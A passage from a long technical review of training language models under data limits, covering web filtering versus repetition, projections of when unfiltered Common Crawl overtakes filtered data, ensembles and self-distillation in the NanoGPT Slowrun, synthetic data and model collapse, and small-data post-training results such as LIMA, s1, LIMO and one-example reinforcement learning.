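| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Doubling the weight decay more than halved the damage from ten passes. As a rule of thumb, Fang and colleagues suggest scaling weight decay with the square root of the number of passes.

The result fits the image experiments, where the filter also still had an advantage at ten passes. Ten passes over the best tenth take as much training as one pass over the looser set. Fang and colleagues expect heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline to do worse than a few passes over RefinedWeb once text is much scarcer than compute. They also found that better collections, which start further ahead, don't tolerate more repetition than worse ones.

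At a fixed number of training tokens, DCLM-Baseline fell behind RefinedWeb after fewer passes over the data when the model was larger. For a model of a given size, training on more tokens increased the number of passes before this happened.

A developer can also repeat some pages more often than others. Fang and colleagues tried repeating pages according to their quality. When they had trillions of tokens to choose from and needed only 138 billion, using one copy of each of the best pages worked best. When they had only 280 billion tokens, many of them near-copies, it was slightly better to include the best pages up to five times and weaker pages less often. That scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for using each of the best pages equally often and 34.1 for a sample that kept the original pattern of copies. So a developer can partly avoid the choice between strict and loose filtering by keeping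 the weaker pages and giving them less weight.

### Training on the unfiltered web

Experiments published in May 2026 tested whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. The experimenters made five filtered versions of a pool of 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text. The rules behind RefinedWeb left fewer than 100 million tokens, under 15% of the pool. The DCLM-Baseline filter left about 13 million, or roughly 2%. The experimenters then trained models of five sizes, from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and tuned the weight decay.

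Small models did better on filtered text. But models that were large enough, and trained for long enough, did best with no filter.

With only 13 million tokens, DCLM-Baseline could hardly have won, so the experimenters tried again with 100 million tokens of it, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool and the looser selections still beat it when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

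They next measured how long it took the unfiltered pool to overtake RefinedWeb as the pool grew. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the results were roughly as follows, with compute from the 6ND rule:

| Tokens in the pool | Passes before the pool overtakes | Tokens processed | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 670 million | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 |

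A pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much compute. This makes sense because a larger pool gives the filter more good pages to choose from, so a model can train on the filtered text for longer before repeating it stops helping. Larger models, by contrast, needed fewer passes over the same pool. The 80-million-parameter model seemed unable to benefit from the unfiltered 10-billion-token pool however long it trained.

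The first row also shows that these conditions are unusual. The model had less than one training token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, and a model trained on the filtered text would have made at least seven passes over it. Fang and colleagues trained their models on much more text and found the opposite result at ten passes.

### Why junk might do no harm

The experimenters also deliberately made the pool worse by adding documents with their words shuffled, up to twice as much text as the pool itself contained. A model with 330 million parameters trained on this mixture predicted ordinary Common Crawl pages better than one trained on the pool alone. The advantage disappeared for the first token of a page, probably because nothing yet indicates whether the page is shuffled. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words tend to occur together. The experimenters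 also added random strings and found that large, well-trained models could tolerate such text.

They explain this with a much simpler learner that predicts outputs by multiplying inputs by a matrix. The rank of the matrix limits how many separate patterns the learner can store. Each kind of text is a task with one pattern, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so each input identifies its task.

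Suppose that ignoring a useful task would add 1 to the average error, and ignoring a junk task would add 3 because junk is more common. A learner with room for only one pattern stores the junk and gets the useful task wrong, unless the junk is filtered out. A learner with room for two stores both, so filtering doesn't help it. In general, the best possible learner stores the patterns that would add the most to the average error if ignored. Its remaining error is the total added by the patterns it has no room for, plus unavoidable noise.

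This plausibly explains why junk might not harm large models, but not why it would help them. The experimenters suggest that poor pages may contain some useful information, or may act like weight decay and keep the model from memorizing the good pages. If they do act like weight decay, model-written text might prevent memorization better.

The assumption that tasks don't overlap also fails when two pages give different answers to the same question. A model of any size will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough. To see how common such errors are, the experimenters had GPT-5 mini judge whether pages containing keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects supported or contradicted the correct answers. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, although most pages did neither.

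In their analysis of false content, a filter helps if it keeps a larger share of the correct pages than of the incorrect ones. If 90% of the relevant pages are correct, and a filter keeps half of the correct pages and a quarter of the incorrect ones, about 95% of the remaining pages are correct. But a filter that discards 99% of the web may discard every page that states a rare fact. The analysis also covered only four subjects, all with distinctive keywords, and the ratio of correct to incorrect pages could be much worse for conspiracy theories or medical myths.

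### The projection to 10^30 FLOPs

From these crossing points, the experimenters estimated how much training compute it would take for all of Common Crawl, at 240 trillion tokens, to become better than the part that passes RefinedWeb's rules. One estimate assumed 600 tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10^30 FLOPs.

The largest pretraining runs are estimated at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, so the crossing point is at some 2,000 times as much compute. It is also at ten times the compute of the 10^29 FLOP run that Epoch AI has forecast for 2030. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, developers would reach the crossing point a year or two after 2030.

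But the estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The full archive is 24,000 times as large as the largest pool in the experiments, which had 10 billion tokens, and 10^30 is more than a billion times the compute in the last row of the table. The fitted lines have an R² above 0.99, but each was fitted to at most five points, one per model size. Some of the crossing points were themselves extrapolated from runs that had stopped too early.

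The agreement between the two methods is also less reassuring than it looks. By the 6ND rule, 600 tokens per parameter at 10^30 FLOPs means a model with 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes over the archive, while four passes at the same compute means a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both methods use the same measured crossings, so they would share any error in them.

The experimenters say that under some conditions, the unfiltered archive may never catch up with RefinedWeb. The amount of training that the unfiltered pool needed to overtake RefinedWeb grew much faster than the pool itself, and after 100 or more passes, models sometimes got worse with further training.

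The extrapolation also covers only RefinedWeb. A stricter filter such as DCLM-Baseline's leaves less text, so it should stop being worthwhile sooner, while one that removes only spam and garbled pages should remain worthwhile for longer. The projection therefore doesn't show when all filtering stops being worthwhile.

Other factors could move the crossing point either way. A large sample of Common Crawl contains more duplicate pages than a small one, though the experimenters expect this to matter little. Their pool dates from before 2023, and later snapshots contain more AI-written text. Better ways to learn from repeated text, or to supplement it with AI-written text, could keep a filtered collection useful for longer.

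### Loss, test scores and post-training

The main measure in these experiments was loss on held-out text, which may favor unfiltered data. In tests by Nait Saada and colleagues, strict filters often raised scores but worsened the loss on good text, so a filter that does badly on this measure could still produce a model that is better at what a developer wants. The experiments also included three easy tests of science and everyday reasoning, which showed roughly the same trends but with much more noise.

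The experimenters trained only ordinary dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers use, might be more sensitive to bad text. The experimenters also did not vary the order or weighting of the text, or post-train the models.

The advantage of a good filter can survive post-training. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared German-language models after instruction fine-tuning. A model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of repeated, strictly filtered text, gave better answers than a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of randomly selected text. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model also took 30% less compute to train. Repetition alone doesn't explain the result, because another filtered selection did badly even with its text repeated 4.8 times.

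### Right today and wrong later

Under the law for repeated data, the same filter can go from the best choice to a poor one. Suppose a strict filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens and a loose one leaves 38 trillion, as with DCLM-Baseline and RefinedWeb. Suppose also that each token in the strict set is worth two in the loose set. The table gives the value of each set in trillions of fresh, loosely filtered tokens.

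| Tokens processed | Passes, strict | Value, strict | Passes, loose | Value, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 3.9 | 28 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 38 trillion | 10 | 59 | 1 | 38 |
| 110 trillion | 29 | 106 | 2.9 | 106 |
| 400 trillion | 105 | 124 | 10.5 | 308 |

At 15 trillion tokens, the length of Llama 3's training, the strict filter makes the run nearly twice as valuable as the loose filter does. At 110 trillion tokens, the two filters give equal value. At 400 trillion, further repetition of the strict set adds almost nothing, and the loose set is worth two and a half times as much as the strict one. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 110 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOPs, or about seven times the current figure of 5 × 10^26.

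The factor of two is an assumption. If a strict token were worth three loose ones, the sets would be equal at about 200 trillion tokens. The calculation also leaves out the finding that larger models tolerate less repetition, which would make the crossover come at fewer tokens. A developer who tests filters on small models without repeating any text will miss the crossover, because the strict filter's advantage is greatest under those conditions.

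## Repeating data and generating new data

A looser filter gives a developer more text to train on, but the web is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text people have put online and when AI developers would need all of it. The figures here come from their 2024 revision.

Their main estimate starts with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimate that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens.

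| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | none given |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | none given |

Much of this text is useless for training, but developers can train on the good part more than once. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on, and that repeating it is as useful as having three to five times as much new text. With middle values for both, the indexed web contains about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, and repeating them could be as useful as training on about 400 trillion new ones.

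In 2024, the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The team combined that trend with a forecast of training compute and estimated that a single run would need the full 400 trillion tokens in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. By the Chinchilla rule, such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOPs.

That forecast still looks reasonable. At their current growth rate, the largest pretraining runs will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOPs in about three years. But the date depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. A run the size of today's largest, 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, needs about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 220 trillion at DeepSeek V4's ratio of 600.

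Private text wouldn't help for long. The team estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, but that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Hiring people to write new text is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

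### Larger models and ensembles

Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, while web text is growing only about 3%, according to figures cited by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They therefore asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text.

With ordinary settings, the result was 3.75. Beyond a certain point, more passes or more parameters made the model worse because it overfit, learning accidental details of its training text that didn't apply to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

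Kim and colleagues first limited overfitting with stronger weight decay. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each model size, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43.

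They then trained groups of models, called ensembles, and averaged each group's predictions. The members trained on the same text, but in different orders and from different random starting parameters. Each member overfits differently, so averaging cancels some of the errors. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles worked best when each member was somewhat more overfit than a good single model would be.

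| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Predicted lowest loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| The same, with unlimited ensemble members | 3.17 | 5.17 |

A saving of 5.17 means the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a saving of 3.75, and the best single model achieved 2.09. By the 6ND rule, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, ten times as much as the single model.

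The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated savings of more than fivefold each time. The fitted curves for the different recipes had nearly the same slope, which suggests that the saving would persist with more text. But Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times as many, so this is weak evidence about commercial models.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Distillation removes most of that extra computation. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained normally. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters.

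The same methods also helped with additional training in mathematics. Starting from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored an average of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team calls this a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it came from using smaller batches, which alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings and might also have improved with smaller batches.

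### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The research company Q Labs turned this question into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), in which contestants try to reach the lowest loss using 100 million tokens from FineWeb. One track has almost no limit on time or hardware, so contestants can win with methods that would be far too slow for the NanoGPT speedrun.

In March 2026, Q Labs announced that its ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had used a tenth of the data to match the performance for which a standard model would normally need a billion tokens. By late April, the lowest loss on the unlimited track had fallen to 3.001. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) then reported a loss of 2.987 and a 12.9-fold saving in data.

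Mandal and colleagues get many ensemble members from each training run. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters until the model settles. The team instead returns to large adjustments every two passes through the data, which pushes the model toward a new solution. They save a copy each time the model settles. Each new copy also learns to imitate the predictions of the copy before it. At the end, the team uses a small sample of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the average.

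They calculate the saving by comparing the loss with the losses of nanochat models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The table applies the same comparison to some of the simpler runs in their paper. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule.

| Method, with 100 million tokens | FLOPs | Loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model, four passes | 4.3 × 10^18 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
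| Eight models, 32 passes each | 2.8 × 10^20 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 2.8 × 10^20 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A single pass already counts as a saving of 2.3, because the contest's model learns more from 100 million tokens than the nanochat models do. Four ordinary passes bring the saving to 4. The ensembles and other new methods contribute the remaining factor of about 3.2 in the total saving of 12.9. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Kim and colleagues, whose comparison recipe already included tuned repetition.

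The gains carried over to three tests of everyday reasoning and science, where q0 averaged 66.0% and the eight separate models 64.4%. Mandal and colleagues convert 66.0% into a 16-fold saving in text, but this is very uncertain. The standard error on each test was about one percentage point, and nanochat's average hardly changed between 1 billion and 1.2 billion tokens, so a tiny difference in accuracy can look like a large saving.

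### What the savings cost

The longest q0 run used about 10^21 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. The real figure is probably about three times that, because the model runs ten of its 30 layers five times for each token, and most of the training also requires predictions from an earlier copy of the model. If text were plentiful, a standard model with a billion parameters could train on the equivalent 1.29 billion tokens using about 8 × 10^18 FLOPs. On these rough assumptions, reducing the text 13-fold multiplied the compute by about 400.

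This is still cheap at the contest's scale. The April record took 68 hours on 32 H100 chips, which would cost about $4,200 at the price Q Labs gives for its first entry. But compute grows much faster than the data saving. Going from four passes to 960 takes 240 times the compute for 3.2 times the saving, and nearly quadrupling q0's compute at the end raises the saving by only 8%.

Poor training settings can make these returns look even worse. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows with the number of passes over the data and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. Weight decay at ten times the usual strength cut the penalty's coefficient by about 70%.

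Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, followed that recipe with fixed settings. With 100 million tokens, the loss reached 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOPs and then rose as they used more compute, largely because larger models and longer runs need stronger weight decay. By adjusting the settings and adding ensembles, they reached a loss of 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

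Baron and colleagues also worked out when a developer should train a second model instead of making the first one larger or training it for longer. With U distinct tokens, this happens at roughly

C = 14,000 × U^1.9

For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, some 7,000 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much text. For the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-Baseline, it would be about 10^28 FLOPs, around 20 times the largest current pretraining run. The team fitted the threshold rule to data sets of 25 million to 400 million tokens, so the second figure extrapolates far beyond that range. It still suggests that ensembles suit a future in which compute is far more plentiful relative to text.

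Some methods that let a model train on less text may also save compute. *q0* and many Slowrun entries use looping, in which a model runs some of its layers several times for each token. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that looping reduced both the text and the total FLOPs needed to reach a given loss, in models of up to a billion parameters. Each token took more computation, but the models needed few enough tokens to make up for it. The models were trained on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so the compute saving may not apply at other ratios.

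### Training on a child's share of words

The Slowrun's 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, which is within the range that a child hears. The best q0 ensemble correctly answered 49% of the simple science questions in ARC-Easy. Even hundreds of passes over the text evidently don't extract everything a good learner could get from that much language, though much of what children know about science doesn't come from words.

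The BabyLM Challenge has tested small data sets of this kind since 2023. Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the standard tracks also limit training to 10 passes over the data but don't limit FLOPs. Contestants can therefore use a lot of computation per word but can't match q0's 960 passes.

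In 2025, the top model trained on 10 million words, as ranked on language tasks, was a masked language model. It learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and its developers changed which words they hid as training went on. Several other strong entries combined filling in blanks with ordinary prediction. A plausible reason is that hiding different words turns the same sentence into a new exercise on each pass, so repetition stays useful for longer.

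Making the text more like what children hear has been less successful. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites research in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. Only 39% of the first contest's text was "developmentally plausible", and the rest was other high-quality text. BabyLM therefore tests the amount of text a child gets much better than the kind. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) extends the contest beyond English, which will test whether its lessons hold for other languages.

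### Three ways to make training text

Developers can also use compute to generate new training text with existing models, in large quantities. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But model-written text may not contain anything a new model couldn't have learned from the original text.

A developer can have a model rewrite existing pages, for example by turning a rambling forum post into questions and answers. The model keeps the facts on the page but expresses them differently. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites work by Maini and others that used rewritten web text as an alternative to repeating data. A fact stated in five ways is harder to memorize as a string of words, so a model trained on all five versions is more likely to learn the fact itself.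 But the rewriting model can fill gaps in the source only with what it learned in its own training, and it may add mistakes.

When a model writes training text from scratch, as with the textbooks and exercises for phi-1, all the information in the text comes from the prompts and that model. Training a student model on this text can let its developer do without a great deal of other text, because the teacher model was already trained on it. As with other distillation, this helps much less when the teacher is the developer's own best model.

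Alternatively, a model can write many answers, and a program can check them and keep only the correct ones. The checker adds information that neither the model nor its training text contained in usable form. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. A developer can expect to find one correct solution by checking about 100 attempts, and identifying it provides about log2(100), or 6.6, bits of information. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the correct solution provides about 20 bits but takes 10,000 times as much computation to find.

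Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned from machine-generated geometry problems. A computer can easily check the rules of a game or the steps of a proof. In 2024 the researchers were unsure whether the same approach would work for ordinary language, where no program can reliably determine whether an essay is insightful or a historical claim is true.

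A more unusual option is to train on artificial patterns before any natural text. Baron and colleagues mention experiments with formal languages and with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. This data contains no facts about the world, but it could teach a model to follow long-range patterns. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats training on artificial patterns and repeating natural text as competing uses of compute once natural text runs out, and compares the two using the best model size for each.

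### Why a student can beat its teacher

Text from an equally small model can help even without a checker. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues generated text with a 300-million-parameter model, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the first and roughly matched the loss of 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size, without the team training a larger model.

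The teacher can't have added information, because it learned everything from the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the student in effect becomes an ensemble of two models: it learns the patterns the teacher found, plus others it finds on its own from a different random start. The generated text helps the student use information already in the original text.

Mandal and colleagues got a similar benefit without generating text. In q0, each copy learns from its predecessor's probabilities for every possible next token as well as from the actual next token. If a sentence continues with "jug", the predecessor's predictions might show that "bowl" and "glass" were also likely, which the original text doesn't reveal. They tried giving these predictions between 20% and 70% of the weight in training, with the rest on the real text, and 45% worked best. Without the predictions,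 the loss at 256 passes rose from 3.003 to 3.028. On the Slowrun's scale, the saving falls from 12.0 to 10.8, so the predictions helped about as much as 10% more text would have.

### Model collapse

These results seem to contradict a well-known warning that models deteriorate when they learn from other models' output. In model collapse, as Villalobos and colleagues summarize the work of Shumailov and others, a series of models that each train on the previous one's text can lose information about human writing and produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text.

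Rare facts can disappear when each model trains only on text written by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears on one in every 1,000 pages, and each model reproduces such facts at exactly the rate they appear in its training data. If a model writes 1,000 pages for the next one, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case no later model can learn it. After ten generations of this, about 84% of such facts will have disappeared. Common facts survive, but the text gradually loses variety.

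If the developer keeps the original pages in every training set, this loss can't happen, because each new model gets another chance to learn the fact. Gerstgrasser and others argued more generally that keeping real data prevents collapse, and Kim and colleagues also stress that their student model improved because they mixed real and generated text. The warning therefore applies to replacing human text, which developers have little reason to do while they still have the archive. It matters more for text collected in the future, some of which will be unlabeled output from other people's models.

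Avoiding collapse doesn't make generated text as good as human text. Villalobos and colleagues also cite findings that repeated training on synthetic data can have diminishing or negative returns, and that loss can improve more slowly as the amount of it grows. Kim and colleagues point out that Gerstgrasser and others compared models without matching their compute or data. Their own experiment controls these better, but it used a tiny data set and only one round of self-training.

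### Which methods raise the ceiling

Repetition, ensembles and self-distillation mostly use more compute to make up for having less text. They get more out of a fixed collection, but the collection still limits how low the loss can go. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, training on 200 million tokens would leave the loss at 3.17 even with unlimited compute, while their fitted curves imply that unlimited text would reduce it to about 1.9. Better weight decay, and perhaps looping, improve the learning method and can reduce the amount of text needed without a matching increase in compute, but they don't add information either.

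Using more compute to save data would also delay a shortage of text by less than two years, even if Kim and colleagues' full 5.17-fold saving applied to the whole stock of text. This assumes that demand for text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. The developer would have to pay for the extra compute during those years, when an ordinary training run would already cost about a hundred times as much as today's.

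A stronger model can raise the limit for a particular student model by rewriting its training data or generating new text, which adds knowledge from outside the student's own data. Raising the limit for the field as a whole requires a source of information beyond existing text, such as a proof checker, the results of running a program or measurements of the physical world. Checkers already provide this in mathematics and programming, where the amount of human text is no longer a firm limit on what a model can learn. How much of that ability carries over to subjects without a checker is uncertain, and will affect how soon a shortage of text slows progress.

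## Small data sets after pretraining

The strongest claims that a little good data can replace a lot come from post-training. Training on 200 million tokens, no matter how many times they are repeated, produces a far worse model than training on trillions. But a model already pretrained on trillions of tokens can improve greatly after training on a thousand examples, or even one.

### A thousand worked answers

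In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with good answers to train Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which could continue a text but had not been trained to answer requests. They took 750 of the prompts from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection. Reviewers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

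The 43% includes ties, so reviewers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The comparison also measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the model could solve hard problems.

In 2025, two teams made a similar claim about hard mathematics. Both started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini generate reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and most of those that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they sampled 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring questions with longer Gemini reasoning. Training on these 1,000 examples raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Forcing the model to continue reasoning when it would have stopped raised the score to 56.7%.

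Training on a random 1,000 examples gave a score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the chosen 1,000, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. The 95% interval for the difference in score between the full and chosen sets runs from −13 to +20 points, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from the larger set.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, chose 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping those that even strong models often failed. They selected clear solutions that checked their own steps, then compared the result with two much larger sets:

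| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

Training on NuminaMath made the model worse, so LIMO's lead over it proves little. OpenThoughts is a better comparison. On the two hardest competition tests, the model trained on its 114,000 examples came within 7 points of the one trained on LIMO's 817. The largest gap, 37 points, was on elementary problems in Chinese, where training on OpenThoughts lowered the model's score by 18 points. That training may have damaged skills the model already had, which is a reason to choose data carefully but does not show that LIMO's examples contain more mathematics.

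### One problem and two million attempts

Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to check the answers, not worked solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 17.6% |
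| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

To choose the problems, the team first trained on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much the model's success rate on each had varied. The ranking may not matter much, since training on many of the problems they tried individually raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points.

One of the best problems is to calculate a wind speed from the pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58% of its attempts. The training set's official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from this problem.

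Training on a single example still took a lot of computation. Each step used 1,024 attempts, and the model reached its best MATH500 score with the wind problem after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts.

Much of the improvement didn't require a correct answer. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only to vary its output more, with no reward, it reached 63.4% on MATH500. They also found that a large part of the gain, whether from one problem or from all 1,209, came from fixing the format of the model's answers. One problem could match 1,209 because both mostly corrected the same fault.

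The number of problems mattered more for a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning. One problem raised its average score by 6.9 points, and sixteen raised it by 10.5. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the single-example claim to physics, chemistry and biology, and reports that a specially designed problem worked better than naturally occurring ones.

### What 1,000 examples leaves out

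The usual explanation is that post-training draws out abilities the model learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggest that their 1,000 examples activated reasoning the model had learned from trillions of tokens.

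LIMA shows how much less data fine-tuning can use than pretraining. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 65 billion parameters needs 1.3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 1.7 million times the roughly 750,000 tokens in LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples. If pretraining took a year, LIMA's 15 passes over the examples would take less than five minutes at the same pace.

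The pretraining text also contains many answers to questions. If answers made up only a thousandth of the text, the model would have been trained on 1.3 billion tokens of them, over 1,700 times as many as in the LIMA examples.

The counts for s1 and LIMO leave out even more. Both teams started with a model that Alibaba had already post-trained to follow instructions. They also used stronger models to write solutions, and the counts omit that input, as they would in any distillation. The s1 team chose its 1,000 examples from 59,000 answers by Gemini. These results are good evidence that a few examples can redirect a trained model, but almost no evidence that a developer could pretrain one on less text.

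### Old abilities or new ones

If examples only draw out existing abilities, they should do little for a model with weaker pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this with Qwen1.5, an older model than Qwen2.5 with the same architecture and number of parameters but less good mathematics and code in its pretraining data. After training on the LIMO examples, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME, so the examples added at most 10 points, compared with about 41 for Qwen2.5.

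Wang and colleagues' results with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fit the same pattern. Training on one problem raised its average score from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 raised it to only 19.8%. The starting model affected scores far more than the number of problems did.

But Qwen2.5 may also have seen the test questions during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from the newly released LiveMathBench. Even random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH500 score.

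On newly generated arithmetic problems, by contrast, only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement. Wu and colleagues report that this training raised the model above its original performance limit, so reinforcement learning probably does more than help a model recall answers. But they used ordinary training on many problems, not one.

Contamination makes the single-example result on MATH500 weak evidence about reasoning. It is less of a concern for the 2024 AIME, where the same Qwen model completed 20% of the problems. However, Wu and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion-parameter model that s1 and LIMO used. Memorization also seems unlikely to explain LIMO's rise from 27.3% to 75.4% on a 2024 Chinese competition, which the LIMO team chose because it was recent.

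A model should need more examples in specialist subjects, where pretraining taught it less. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), which includes tests on cybersecurity, training on 100 randomly chosen worked examples gave 90% to 98% of the accuracy of training on the full set. But using all the examples raised scores by another 3 to 5 points on three specialist tests. The paper attributes this to additional knowledge of the subject, which came with some loss of general ability.

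A cleaner experiment would use a subject that didn't exist during pretraining, such as a newly invented programming language. If a thousand examples made a model fluent in it, existing knowledge of that language could not explain the result.

### When more examples help

*s1* compares its model, trained on 1,000 examples, with one that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 answers from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek's model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, and s1 scored 56.7%. The number of examples may not explain the whole gap, because the two models learned from different teacher models. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could do as well.

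Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for reasoning models. With the data recipe held fixed, scores generally rose as they increased the set from 316 to 31,600 examples, most clearly in mathematics and code. Successive versions of the project's models, each with about 7 billion parameters, also improved:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
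|---|---|---|---|
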